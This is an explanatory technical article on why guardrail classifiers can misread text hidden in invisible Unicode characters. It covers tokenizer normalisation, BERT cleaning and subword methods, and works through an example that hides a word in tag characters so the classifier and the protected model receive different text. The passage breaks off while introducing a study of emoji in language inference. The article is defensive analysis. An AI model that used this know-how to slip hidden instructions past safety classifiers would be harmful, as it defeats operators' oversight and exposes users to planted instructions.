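# How tokenizers make guardrail classifiers misread hidden Unicode text

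## How text reaches a guardrail classifier

A guardrail classifier is a model that labels text as acceptable or not, before or after a large language model (the protected model) handles that text. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use these classifiers to block inputs such as dangerous requests or web pages with planted instructions, and often to screen replies too. Both models receive text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are the numbered units into which a program called a tokenizer divides text, and the classifier usually has a different tokenizer from the protected model.

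Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, includes characters that normally display nothing. A person sees only the visible part of a message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which introduces a test of invisible instructions, points out that a language model operates on tokens made from the whole input. If the classifier's tokenizer drops the invisible part and the protected model's tokenizer keeps it, the protected model receives a different text from the one the classifier approved.

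### A small model in front of a large one

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a convenient example because its job is narrow. A developer passes in a string and gets back a label, "benign" or "malicious", with a score. In Meta's demonstration, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The classifier comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the values a model learns in training). Both belong to the BERT family of compact models, which are better suited to labelling text than writing it. Meta trained them on a large corpus of known attacks, including prompt injections, where text from a third party carries instructions into a model's input, and jailbreaks, which aim to override a model's built-in safety features.

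The classifier is small because it runs on every request, and often on every response, and users wait for it each time. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents in production, sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for nine calls in ten, to keep the check to a small enough share of the application's total time that people don't notice it. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives a typical limit of under 50 milliseconds. Llama Prompt Guard 2 meets both limits. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that it took a little over 9 milliseconds per input on an Nvidia H100 chip and used between 1 and 2 gigabytes of memory.

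Developers can also build a guardrail from a large generative model that writes its verdict. According to *COGNIT-Guard*, such guards have 7 to 70 billion parameters and are substantially slower than lightweight classifiers. The extra size may improve performance little. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a model with 395 million parameters matched much larger guards that reason before they answer, at about a hundredth of the cost, but left open whether this was because small classifiers are good or because the benchmarks are poor. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* uses a few billion parameters for each call and still has a median response time of 19 to 25 milliseconds.

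A guardrail classifier cannot simply adopt the protected model's tokenizer, because a model works only with the tokenizer it had in training. Each token is a number, and training attaches a set of learned values to that number. Developers normally make a guardrail classifier by training an existing pretrained model further on labelled examples, so the classifier keeps that model's tokenizer. Separation is also useful in practice. *COGNIT-Guard* describes a standalone guardrail as one decoupled from the protected model's weights, which lets an operator replace either without changing the other, and Meta offers the same Prompt Guard for both its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models. But this separation does not ensure that the two tokenizers keep the same characters.

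### Code points, bytes and displayed characters

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. For example, the lowercase Latin letter "a" is U+0061. Code points range from U+0000 to U+10FFFF, a total of 1,114,112, and most are still unassigned.

Software stores and sends code points as bytes, usually using UTF-8 on the internet. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, specifies one byte for each ASCII character (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation) and two for each code point in many other alphabets. Code points from U+0800 to U+FFFF take three bytes. Those above U+FFFF, which include most emoji and the tag characters discussed below, take four.

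A reader may see one character where the text contains several code points. The flag of England emoji is an extreme case, with seven code points that take up 28 bytes: a black flag, five invisible characters and an invisible terminator. Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2026) treats every such sequence as one indivisible unit for editing, so a cursor moves past the whole flag in one step and the user has no reason to notice the parts.

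Conversely, different code points can look the same. In most fonts, readers can't distinguish the Latin "o" from the Cyrillic "o" or the Greek omicron. Unicode keeps such lookalikes, or homoglyphs, separate because merging them would cause errors. For example, Latin "B" and Greek capital beta look alike, but their lower-case forms, "b" and "β", do not, so software that treated the capitals as one character would corrupt text in one language or the other. The Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines* state that no character encoding is free of this kind of spoofing and that applications have to deal with it themselves. To a classifier, a word with one Cyrillic letter in it is a different string from the ordinary word, even if every reader takes them for the same.

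### From text to tokens

Most tokenizers process text in the same order, though their details differ considerably. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source library, describes four steps. A normaliser rewrites the text, a splitter (which the library calls a pre-tokenizer) cuts it into pieces, a subword model turns the pieces into numbered tokens, and a last step adds any special markers that the classifier expects. Only the subword model is mandatory. The developers of each model choose the rest once, before training.

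The normaliser may apply one of Unicode's standard normalisation forms, which rewrite equivalent character sequences into a single sequence. It may also lower-case the text, strip accents or apply custom replacements. Hugging Face's *Components* lists a ready-made normaliser that reproduces the original BERT's, with options for cleaning text, lower-casing, stripping accents and handling Chinese characters. Much of this makes sense for a small model, which needs fewer examples to learn what a word means if "Café", "café" and "cafe" all arrive as the same word. However, later stages cannot use anything the normaliser has removed.

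Next, the splitter divides the text into pieces, typically at spaces and punctuation, and no token can span two pieces. A developer can set the splitter to discard whatever matches a given pattern, so characters can disappear at this stage too.

The subword model converts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps tens or hundreds of thousands of words and word fragments. WordPiece, the method in BERT, splits a word by repeatedly taking the longest entry that matches the start of the remaining characters. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters and joins the pairs that occurred together most often in the text used to build the vocabulary. Unigram, another common method, compares different ways of splitting the word and picks the most probable. When a character is not in the vocabulary, some tokenizers insert an unknown token, a placeholder for anything unfamiliar. Others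 fall back on the character's UTF-8 bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary with an entry for each can represent any text.

Finally, truncation cuts the list of tokens to the length the classifier can accept. In the Hugging Face library, this happens after the subword stage and just before the special markers are added, and by default it removes tokens from the end. Llama Prompt Guard 2 has a window of 512 tokens, about a page of English, and Meta recommends that developers split longer prompts into segments and scan every one. The system in *Persona Guardrail* instead rejects prompts above its limit, which excludes 2.1% of production traffic. A service that does neither leaves all text after the cut unscreened, whether visible or hidden.

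The classifier receives only the token IDs, but the library also records which part of the original text each token came from. That record can help an engineer find out what went missing.

### Characters that display nothing

People need some invisible Unicode characters to write Persian, Hindi or Japanese, or to send a family emoji. The table lists the kinds that matter most here, with each one's general category, the two-letter code Unicode uses to classify every code point.

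| Kind | Main code points | General category | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners | U+200C and U+200D | Cf (format character) | Persian and Indic spelling; family emoji |
| Tag characters | U+E0020 to U+E007F | Cf (format character) | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Mn (nonspacing mark) | Emoji or text style; variants of Chinese and Japanese characters |

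Joiners control how neighbouring characters connect. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes the zero width joiner, U+200D, as a request for a closer connection than usual, and the zero width non-joiner, U+200C, as a request for a looser one. Persian, which uses the Arabic script, sometimes needs the non-joiner to separate letters that would normally run together. In Indic scripts, a joiner after a consonant and a virama (the sign that removes the consonant's built-in vowel) produces a shortened "half-form" of the consonant, while a non-joiner keeps that consonant from fusing with the next. The joiner has a newer use in emoji, where an adult, a joiner and a child make one family picture. The Unicode Consortium specifies that on a phone without that picture, the joiner has no effect and the two people appear side by side.

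A variation selector specifies how the character before it should appear. U+FE0F selects the colourful emoji style and U+FE0E the plain text style, so the same heart can appear red or black. Unicode encodes 1,002 Chinese, Japanese and Korean ideographs a second time for compatibility with older standards. Normalisation replaces each of these with its ordinary counterpart, which loses the difference in shape. A variation selector after the ordinary character preserves that difference, because normalisation leaves the selector in place. Mongolian also uses variation selectors. The Unicode Consortium publishes three lists of permitted combinations, and a selector outside those lists has no effect on the display, so a defender can check selectors against the lists instead of banning them.

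Tag characters are invisible counterparts of the ASCII characters. The Unicode Consortium introduced them so that plain text could carry a label for its language. The scheme proved complicated and unnecessary, and version 5.1 of the standard deprecated the characters, but versions 8.0 and 9.0 brought nearly all of them back for emoji. A black flag followed by tag characters for "gbeng" and a terminator now displays as the flag of England, with "gbsct" for Scotland and "gbwls" for Wales. Software determines which flag to draw by subtracting E0000 (in hexadecimal) from each tag character's code point, which gives an ordinary letter. The Unicode Consortium designed tag characters to stay strictly separate from the content of a text, so that programs could ignore them by a trivial rule. A tokenizer that discards them is, in that sense, behaving as their designers expected.

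By design, all these characters stay invisible even on a device that does not support them. When a device lacks the font for a Hindi letter, it should show a box so the reader knows something is there. But a joiner has no shape of its own and only affects its neighbours, so a box in its place would be clutter. The Unicode Consortium therefore keeps a list of "default ignorable" code points for which software should display nothing. It leaves control and private-use characters off the list to avoid security problems, and recommends a visible symbol for any that a program cannot interpret.

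Tokenizers and cleaning scripts often filter characters by Unicode general category. A filter that removes category Cf deletes joiners and tag characters but misses variation selectors, which are classed as combining marks, like accents. A filter that strips accents by removing category Mn deletes variation selectors but leaves joiners and tag characters. A developer using either filter may wrongly believe that it has removed all invisible characters. Both filters also damage legitimate text. For example, removing the tag characters from the flag of England emoji turns it into a black flag.

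### When two texts produce the same tokens

The line "Have a lovely day 🙂" has 19 code points and takes 22 bytes in UTF-8. Five tag characters, U+E0068, U+E0065, U+E006C, U+E006C and U+E006F, can be added after the emoji to spell a hidden "hello". Each takes four bytes, so the line grows to 42 bytes, but it looks the same on most screens. The tag sequence is ill-formed because it has no terminator, and the Unicode Consortium recommends that software that supports tag sequences show a missing-emoji symbol for ill-formed ones. Software without that support shows only the smiling face.

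Whether a classifier can tell the two lines apart depends first on its tokenizer. Call everything that happens between the raw text and the token numbers T, including any cleaning beforehand and any truncation afterwards. Call the classifier's network g, a function that turns token numbers into a label. The label for a text x is then g(T(x)). If two different texts x and y have the same tokens, so that T(x) = T(y), it follows that

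g(T(x)) = g(T(y)),

and the classifier must give both texts the same label.

This holds however the classifier is trained, because training changes g but not T. A larger network does not help either. Suppose a developer adds thousands of friendly lines with hidden attacks to the training data, all labelled malicious. If the tokenizer deletes tag characters, these examples reach the network as ordinary friendly lines with the wrong label. The network cannot learn to detect the hidden text from them and can only learn to give friendly lines higher scores, which causes more false alarms.

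Suppose the version with the hidden attack makes up a share p of all traffic and the clean version a share q. Whichever label the classifier gives both versions, it is wrong about one of them, so its error rate is at least the smaller of p and q. Clean messages are normally far more common than their altered versions, so a classifier that minimizes errors will accept both. It will miss every hidden attack of that form, but its overall accuracy will hardly drop, so an evaluation on ordinary traffic could easily overlook the problem.

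The argument applies only when the label depends on the tokens alone. It doesn't cover a separate check on the raw text, such as a rule that counts tag characters, or a second classifier with a different tokenizer. Giving two texts identical tokens can also be harmless. A tokenizer that lower-cases everything deliberately treats "Hello" and "hello" as the same, and for most screening this loses nothing important. Harm arises when the protected model's tokenizer keeps the two texts distinct and the model acts on the difference.

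If the tokens do differ, training could in principle teach the classifier to separate the two texts, but in practice it may still fail if the training data lacks suitable examples. The next step is therefore to find out what a given tokenizer does with the hidden "hello". Unless its vocabulary contains tag characters, there are three likely outcomes.

The tokenizer may delete the five hidden characters. The doctored line then has the same tokens as the clean one, so the argument above applies in full. Hiding a different word of any length in the clean line would also produce those tokens.

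Merging hidden characters into an unknown token loses less information than deleting them. The placeholder shows that something unfamiliar was there, so a classifier might learn to treat it as a warning sign, but it cannot distinguish "hello" from another hidden word that leaves the same placeholder. The warning sign is also unreliable. If the smiling face is missing from the vocabulary too, and the splitter keeps it in one piece with the tag characters, a tokenizer that replaces whole pieces may produce a single unknown token both for the emoji alone and for the emoji with its hidden word. The clean and doctored lines are then identical, just as they are when the tokenizer deletes the tag characters.

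If the tokenizer splits the hidden characters into bytes, the content survives. The hidden word becomes as many as 20 tokens, or fewer if the vocabulary has entries for common runs of bytes. All five tag characters begin with the same three bytes (F3, A0 and 81 in hexadecimal) and differ only in the fourth, so three quarters of those 20 tokens don't help distinguish the letters. Twenty tokens is also a lot for a five-letter word, about 4% of a 512-token window. A classifier trained on few such byte runs may well label the line as though they were noise, but more training could help because the tokens still encode the hidden word.

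## What Unicode normalisation removes and what it leaves

Depending on its rules, the normaliser can delete the hidden "hello" before the subword model runs. Unicode's normalisation forms leave tag characters and variation selectors in place. But many tokenizers also apply their own cleaning rules, and in a typical BERT-style classifier these delete the hidden word.

### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

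Unicode often has more than one way to write the same character. For example, "é" can be a single code point, U+00E9, or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls these two sequences canonically equivalent, meaning they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike. Some single characters are also canonically equivalent to each other, such as the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega, or the angstrom sign and the Swedish letter "Å".

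Compatibility equivalence is weaker. It links characters that have the same basic identity but may differ in appearance or behaviour, such as the ligature "ﬁ" and the letters "fi", or the full-width "Ａ" of East Asian typesetting and the ordinary "A". Replacing a character with its compatibility equivalent can change the meaning of a text. For example, "2⁵", which means 32, becomes "25". The Unicode Consortium therefore warns developers not to apply compatibility normalisation blindly to arbitrary text. It compares the operation to changing upper case to lower case, which helps to identify a word but also alters it.

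### The four forms

Unicode has four normalisation forms. In their names, D stands for decomposition, C for composition and K for compatibility. The table shows each form's effect on "ﬁancé", written here as five code points, with the ligature "ﬁ" and the "é" each taking one.

| Form | Operation | Result | Code points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | Canonical decomposition | ﬁ, a, n, c, e, accent | 6 |
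| NFC | Canonical decomposition, then composition | ﬁ, a, n, c, é | 5 |
| NFKD | Compatibility decomposition | f, i, a, n, c, e, accent | 7 |
| NFKC | Compatibility decomposition, then canonical composition | f, i, a, n, c, é | 6 |

All four forms begin with decomposition, which replaces each character with the parts listed in Unicode's data and repeats until nothing splits further. NFD and NFC use only the canonical entries, while NFKD and NFKC also use the compatibility entries.

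Next, the software sorts combining marks by a number called the combining class. A "q" with one dot above and one below then has the same sequence of code points whichever dot the writer typed first. Letters and most other characters have class zero and never move.

NFD and NFKD stop there. NFC and NFKC then join pairs for which Unicode has a canonical composite, so "e" and its accent become "é". They do not rebuild ligatures or full-width letters, because those are only compatibility equivalents.

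The Unicode Consortium guarantees that normalising text a second time to the same form leaves it unchanged, and that applying several forms in sequence gives the same result as applying a single one. For example, running NFKC and then NFC gives the same result as running NFKC alone.

Any piece cut from normalised text is still normalised, but joining normalised pieces can produce text that isn't. If one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining accent, the joined text is no longer in NFC. An application that normalises a user's message and then inserts it into a longer prompt has to normalise again around the joins for the whole prompt to be in NFC.

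### Why tokenizers normalise

Normalisation reduces the number of spellings a tokenizer has to handle. The Japanese syllable "ga", for example, can be written as one code point or as "ka" plus a voicing mark. The "ka" and the mark each also have a half-width version, so the pair can be written four ways, for five spellings in all. NFC merges only the single code point and the ordinary pair, while NFKC converts all five spellings to the same code point.

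Without normalisation, a vocabulary could need several entries for one word, each with its own learned values. Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times in the training data, 900 in one spelling and 100 in another. The entry for the rarer spelling gets only 100 examples. If the normaliser merges the spellings, one entry gets all 1,000 and the vocabulary has room for another word.

If an attacker writes a dangerous request in full-width letters, NFKC converts them to ordinary letters, so a guardrail classifier can recognise the request even if its training data had no full-width examples.

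### What survives all four forms

The next table covers the kinds of character that matter most for hidden or disguised text. Its last column is for NFKC_Casefold, a related operation discussed below.

| Kind | Example | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accented letters | é (U+00E9) | é | e, accent | é | e, accent | é |
| Full-width letters | Ａ (U+FF21) | Unchanged | Unchanged | A | A | a |
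| Lookalikes from other scripts | Cyrillic о (U+043E) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Joiners | U+200D | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Variation selectors | U+FE0F | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Tag characters | U+E0068 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Deleted |

Normalisation leaves the invisible characters in place because none of its three steps applies to them. They have no decomposition, their combining class is zero so they are never reordered, and Unicode has no composite character that includes them. The ASCII characters and the emoji also stay the same, so all four normalisation forms return the doctored line from the running example unchanged.

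The Unicode Consortium promises that normalised text made up of assigned characters will stay normalised in every later version of Unicode. The doctored line is already in NFKC, so no future version of NFKC can remove its tag characters without breaking that promise.

Unicode normalisation deliberately does not delete invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard, Version 17.0.0* (2025) allows software that claims to preserve a text's meaning to change the text only by replacing characters with their canonical equivalents. Deleting a character that the software cannot interpret counts as changing the meaning. If normalisation deleted non-joiners, it would merge Persian spellings that differ only in that character.

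NFKC merges some lookalikes but not others. It turns full-width letters and the bold or script letters of mathematical notation into ordinary ones, because Unicode lists them as variants of the same letters. But a Cyrillic "о" stays separate from its Latin lookalike in every normalisation form. Some Cyrillic letters decompose, but into other Cyrillic letters and combining marks.

A developer who puts NFKC in front of a classifier and tests it on full-width and mathematical letters will see both return to normal, and might wrongly conclude that it handles disguised text in general. The same setup would leave a Cyrillic lookalike or a hidden "hello" unchanged. The hidden characters are still in the text, so a later check could find them.

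### NFKC_Casefold deletes invisible characters

The Unicode Standard does define one operation that removes these characters, NFKC_Casefold. It replaces each character with its compatibility equivalent, removes case differences, deletes every default-ignorable code point and then applies NFC. It turns both the clean line and the doctored line into "have a lovely day 🙂".

The Unicode Consortium designed NFKC_Casefold for comparing identifiers, such as usernames or variable names in a program. Two usernames that differ only in an invisible joiner look the same to readers, so a website has good reason to treat them as one. In a message to a language model, however, the invisible characters may be the part that matters. NFKC_Casefold removes them, so a classifier that receives only its output can't tell whether the message contained anything hidden.

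Operations with similar names are easy to confuse. Python's `str.casefold` removes differences of case, but it does not apply compatibility normalisation or delete invisible characters. Hugging Face's documentation page *Normalizers* wrongly describes NFKC as the normalisation that `str.casefold` uses. On the doctored line, `str.casefold` would lowercase the capital "H" and keep the hidden word.

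Developers who want to find default-ignorable characters rather than delete them can use Unicode's published list in `DerivedCoreProperties.txt`. The Unicode Consortium advises against reconstructing such lists from simpler properties like the general category.

### What BERT's cleaning deletes

BERT-style tokenizers do not use NFKC_Casefold, but they can delete the same hidden word. The source code of *tokenizers 0.22.2*, a release of Hugging Face's library, has a normaliser with four steps, which run in this order:

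1. Cleaning deletes the null character, the replacement character (U+FFFD) and anything the code counts as a control character. It also turns tabs, line breaks and other whitespace into ordinary spaces.
2. Chinese characters get a space on each side, so that the splitter separates them.
3. Accent stripping applies NFD and then deletes every nonspacing mark.
4. Lower-casing changes capitals to small letters.

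A developer can switch each step on or off. By default, the code strips accents whenever it lower-cases text, so the lower-case text that an "uncased" model receives normally has no accents. A "cased" model receives text with its capitals and accents intact.

Hugging Face's cleaning code treats many more characters as control characters than Unicode does. Unicode's control category has only 65 members, but the code calls a function from the *unicode_categories* library that also returns true for format and private-use characters. Joiners and tag characters are format characters, so the cleaning step deletes them. Variation selectors are nonspacing marks, so the cleaning step leaves them in, and the normaliser removes them only if it also strips accents.

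An assessor should read the cleaning function's code rather than its comments. The comments in both libraries list unassigned code points among the characters it catches, but the code never checks for them. The lookup tables also appear to be about ten years old, since their ranges for Chinese and Tangut characters end where they did in Unicode 9.0, released in 2016. Format characters added since then would probably get through, but the function still catches joiners and tag characters, which are older. *Module bert*, the documentation for the later release 0.23.1, lists the same lookup library as a dependency.

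With the default settings, the normaliser first cleans the doctored line by deleting the five tag characters, which reduces it from 24 code points to 19. The second step does nothing because there are no Chinese characters, and the third does nothing because there are no accents. Lower-casing then produces "have a lovely day 🙂". The clean line gives the same result, so the two lines will have identical tokens and must get the same label.

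Microsoft's .NET version of the same name, *BertNormalizer.cs*, deletes only the characters that Unicode itself classes as control characters and keeps format characters. The table compares the two versions.

| Kind | Hugging Face, accents stripped | Hugging Face, accents kept | Microsoft, accents stripped | Microsoft, accents kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners | Deleted | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
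| Variation selectors | Deleted | Kept | Deleted | Kept |
| Tag characters | Deleted | Deleted | Kept | Kept |

Microsoft's normaliser would pass all five tag characters in the doctored line to the subword model. It also deletes tabs and line breaks, so two words on separate lines can run together, whereas Hugging Face turns those characters into spaces. If a team trained a classifier with one library and deployed it with the other, the classifier could receive different tokens in production than in training. Tests of the training setup would then be poor evidence of how the deployed classifier behaves.

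*text.FastBertNormalizer*, the version for Google's TensorFlow framework, replaces control characters with spaces instead of deleting them. If it counts tag characters as control characters, the hidden "hello" would become five spaces at the end of the line, and a splitter that discards spaces would then remove them. The replacement matters more in the middle of a word, because a space splits the word in two, whereas deletion would leave it whole.

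### SentencePiece stores its rules in the model file

SentencePiece, a tokenizer toolkit from Google, takes another approach. It stores a table of replacements inside each model file, and at each point in the text it applies the longest rule that matches. A rule with an empty result deletes the characters it matches. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* lists five ready-made options:

| Option | Effect |
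|---|---|
| `nmt_nfkc` (default) | NFKC with additional changes around spaces |
| `nfkc` | NFKC |
| `nmt_nfkc_cf` | The default rules plus case folding, which is mostly lower-casing |
| `nfkc_cf` | NFKC plus case folding |
| `identity` | No normalisation |

SentencePiece's `nfkc` option does not fully implement NFKC, because the toolkit's replacement method cannot reproduce the whole procedure. Its `nfkc_cf` option also differs from NFKC_Casefold. It is documented as NFKC plus case folding, and neither step deletes default-ignorable characters, as NFKC_Casefold does.

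Tag characters have no NFKC replacement and are not spaces, so with only the default rules, the five in the doctored line should reach the subword model.

The default's effect on zero-width characters is harder to predict. A rule about spaces might well cover those that mark a boundary between words, such as the zero width space, but the joiners don't mark one. A rule could keep such a character, delete it or turn it into an ordinary space, and each choice causes problems for some language. If a Persian non-joiner becomes a space, for example, one word turns into two. The description "around spaces" doesn't specify which characters the default affects, so an assessor has to look at the rules themselves. SentencePiece publishes them in two files, `nfkc.tsv` and `nmt_nfkc.tsv`, and comparing these line by line shows every difference.

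The published files may not match the rules a particular classifier uses. Its developers may have chosen another option or written their own table, and the model file keeps the rules it was built with. The toolkit's `spm_normalize` command applies the rules from a given model file to any text. Hugging Face's library extracts the same table when it loads a SentencePiece model, so a classifier should keep its original rules there too.

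### Deleting the evidence before anyone inspects it

Deleting invisible characters can make a disguised word easier for a classifier to detect. If someone puts a joiner in the middle of a forbidden word, BERT's cleaning removes it and the classifier receives the ordinary word. But when the invisible characters carry the content, the same step deletes what the classifier was supposed to check.

It also matters where the tag characters are deleted. If an application removes them once and sends the cleaned text to both models, the protected model never receives the hidden word. The operator still loses a warning that a web page or user tried to hide something, since tag characters outside a flag emoji are suspicious even before anyone decodes them. But if only the classifier's tokenizer deletes them, the classifier approves a friendly line while the protected model receives both that line and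 the hidden word.

The normaliser's output may mislead an engineer who investigates such a case. The text "have a lovely day 🙂" looks harmless and accurately records what the classifier received, but it doesn't show what the protected model received. If the engineer had instead wrongly relied on NFKC to remove the hidden characters, they would still be in the text and a later check could find them. Once a normaliser has deleted them, they can only be recovered from a copy of the raw text.

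Deleting a code point after a filter has checked the text can expose a word the filter was meant to catch. Suppose a filter looks for "hello" and receives "hel" and "lo" with an unfamiliar code point between them. The filter finds nothing, but if a later program deletes the code point, the word appears. The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends against deleting noncharacters, 66 code points reserved for software's internal use, when they arrive from outside. It suggests replacing them with U+FFFD, a visible symbol that marks a problem in the text. The Consortium's longer report on such risks, *Unicode Security Considerations*, has had no maintenance since 2014 and newer documents supersede parts of it, but the advice on noncharacters is in the current standard.

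An application might replace every suspicious character with U+FFFD to alert the classifier. But BERT's cleaning also deletes U+FFFD, so the normalisers from both Hugging Face and Microsoft would remove the warning before it reached the classifier's network.

Deleting format characters can also change the meaning of visible text. Unicode has three rarely used format characters that separate a passage from an annotation on it. The Unicode Consortium says that removing only these markers merges the annotation into the main text, which makes the text unreadable or, worse, can reverse its meaning. It advises software either to keep everything or to remove the annotation along with its markers. Hugging Face's cleaning removes the markers and keeps the annotation.

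BERT's normaliser can do this without violating the Unicode Standard, because the rule against changing a text's meaning applies only to software presented as preserving it, and tokenizers are not. Stray control characters are usually just noise in web text, and deleting them does little harm in a model that sorts reviews or answers search queries. Deleting them becomes a problem when developers build a security check on a normaliser designed for other work.

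In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Unicode Consortium members Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) propose a stricter approach to "misplaced" invisible characters, which serve no legitimate purpose where they appear. Examples include a variation selector with no suitable character before it and a tag character outside a valid emoji sequence. They want software to show the user a missing-character symbol rather than interpret or ignore a misplaced character. Their reasons include attacks that plant instructions in text for a language model to read.

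The five tag characters in the doctored line would count as misplaced because they follow a smiling face and do not form a valid flag. Freytag and colleagues proposed the change for Unicode 18.0. It concerns what people see on a screen, so it would not by itself alter any tokenizer. A guardrail could still apply the same test to the text before any cleaning and detect the doctored line without decoding the hidden word.

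## What subword tokenizers do with characters they do not know

SentencePiece's default rules and Microsoft's version of BERT's normaliser leave the doctored line's five tag characters in the text. The subword model then has to represent them, although its vocabulary probably has no entry for any of them. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025), a formal study of byte-level tokenizers, lists three things a tokenizer can do with text outside its vocabulary: fail with an error, drop the text, or replace it. Most tokenizers replace it, either with an unknown token or with UTF-8 bytes.

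### WordPiece can lose a whole word

WordPiece processes one piece of text at a time, usually a word, and repeatedly takes the longest match in its vocabulary. Entries that continue a word start with "##". If the vocabulary contains "love" and "##ly" but not "lovely", WordPiece tries "lovely", "lovel" and then "love", which matches. It then matches the rest of the word with "##ly".

If an invisible tag character follows the "y" in "lovely", WordPiece still finds "love" and "##ly", but no vocabulary entry matches the last character. It then discards both tokens and returns one unknown token for the whole word. A person still sees "Have a lovely day", but the classifier receives "have a", an unknown token and "day".

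In *Efficiency Measured in English*, Pramod (2026) ran three tokenizers on 400 sentences in each of eleven scripts. One of them, multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokenizer, has no characters from Odia, a script of eastern India, in its vocabulary. It produced an average of 1.10 tokens per Odia word, and 87.9% of those were unknown tokens, so nearly every word became the same placeholder. By token count alone, this was multilingual BERT's best result for any script, ahead of 1.32 tokens per word for Latin.

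WordPiece replaces a whole piece with one unknown token, so the clean and doctored lines can become identical if the smiling face is missing from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes the smiling face, the clean line ends with that token and the doctored line ends with one unknown token, however long the hidden text is.

### Unigram merges neighbouring unknown characters

Unigram gives each vocabulary entry a probability and chooses the split whose probabilities have the highest product. If "lovely" has a probability of 0.0001, "love" 0.001 and "ly" 0.01, Unigram keeps the word whole, because splitting it scores only 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. To avoid testing every split, the software moves through the text from left to right and stores only the best split of the text up to each position.

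Unigram gives the unknown token a very low score, so its search uses that token only for a character that no vocabulary entry covers. The letters on either side keep their normal tokens. If a tag character follows "lovely", the classifier receives the token for "lovely" and then an unknown token, whereas WordPiece would have replaced the whole word with an unknown token.

SentencePiece merges neighbouring unknown characters into a single unknown token. C-Kernel-Engine's *Viterbi DP Byte Fallback*, the documentation of an independent tokenizer, describes this behaviour, which its developers copied to match SentencePiece's tokens. Hugging Face's library offers the same behaviour for byte-pair encoding through the `fuse_unk` option. Without it, each unknown character gets its own unknown token. An assessor can tell which rule a tokenizer follows by encoding one unknown character, then five in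 a row, and comparing the token counts.

With merging, the hidden "hello" adds one unknown token to the line, as would a hidden paragraph. Without merging, "hello" adds five unknown tokens, which reveal its length but none of its letters. If the smiling face is also unknown, SentencePiece merges it with the tag characters, and the two lines produce identical tokens, as they do with WordPiece.

Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, call its design lossless, which they define as

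Decode(Encode(Normalize(text))) = Normalize(text).

This promise covers only normalised text, so it excludes anything the normaliser deletes. It also fails when a list of token numbers includes the unknown token, because SentencePiece uses the same number for every unknown character and the decoder cannot recover the original from it.

### Byte fallback and byte-level BPE

Byte fallback solves this problem by replacing each unknown character with one token for each of its UTF-8 bytes. Firestone and colleagues give an example from Google's Gemma 3, which uses it. An Old Church Slavonic word for "many-eyed" contains the letter ꙮ, which appears in a single fifteenth-century manuscript. Gemma 3's tokenizer splits this letter into three byte tokens and represents the rest of the word with ordinary tokens. Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* lists byte fallback as an option, off by default,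 for byte-pair encoding and Unigram.

Byte-level byte-pair encoding, or byte-level BPE, joins frequent pairs as standard BPE does, but starts from the 256 byte values instead of characters. It tokenizes new text by applying the same joins in the order it learned them. Common words and characters become single tokens, while rare characters stay split into several tokens.

These fragments do not always follow character boundaries. In an example from Firestone and colleagues, an OpenAI tokenizer splits the first letter of the *Rigveda* in Sanskrit into a two-byte token and a one-byte token, neither of which is a valid character on its own.

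The two methods can give different token counts for the hidden "hello". Byte fallback uses 20 tokens if the tag characters have no entries in the vocabulary. Byte-level BPE needs only 10 if its vocabulary has an entry for the three bytes that the tag characters share.

The table shows what each method does to the hidden word, assuming the normaliser kept it and the vocabulary has no entries for tag characters.

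| Method | Difference between the clean and doctored lines | Effect of a longer hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece, smiling face in vocabulary | One unknown token replaces the smiling face | None |
| WordPiece, smiling face missing | None | None |
| Unigram with merging, smiling face in vocabulary | One added unknown token | None |
| Unigram with merging, smiling face missing | None | None |
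| Character-based BPE without merging | Five added unknown tokens | One more per character |
| Byte fallback | 20 added byte tokens | Four more per character |
| Byte-level BPE | Up to 20 added tokens | Up to four more per character |

Only the last two methods, byte fallback and byte-level BPE, preserve the letters. Firestone and colleagues surveyed the tokenizers of well-known large language models and found that every family uses one of the two. Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma use byte fallback. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 use byte-level BPE. A classifier whose tokenizer uses unknown tokens can therefore receive less of a message than any of these models would. Firestone and colleagues knew of no experiment that had compared the two methods directly.

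### Emoji in a test of language inference

Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, tested how unknown tokens and byte fragments affect accuracy on natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The two main models, like guardrail classifiers, read text and return a label. ELECTRA-small has 14 million parameters and a WordPiece vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, and RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters and a byte-level BPE vocabulary of about 50,000.

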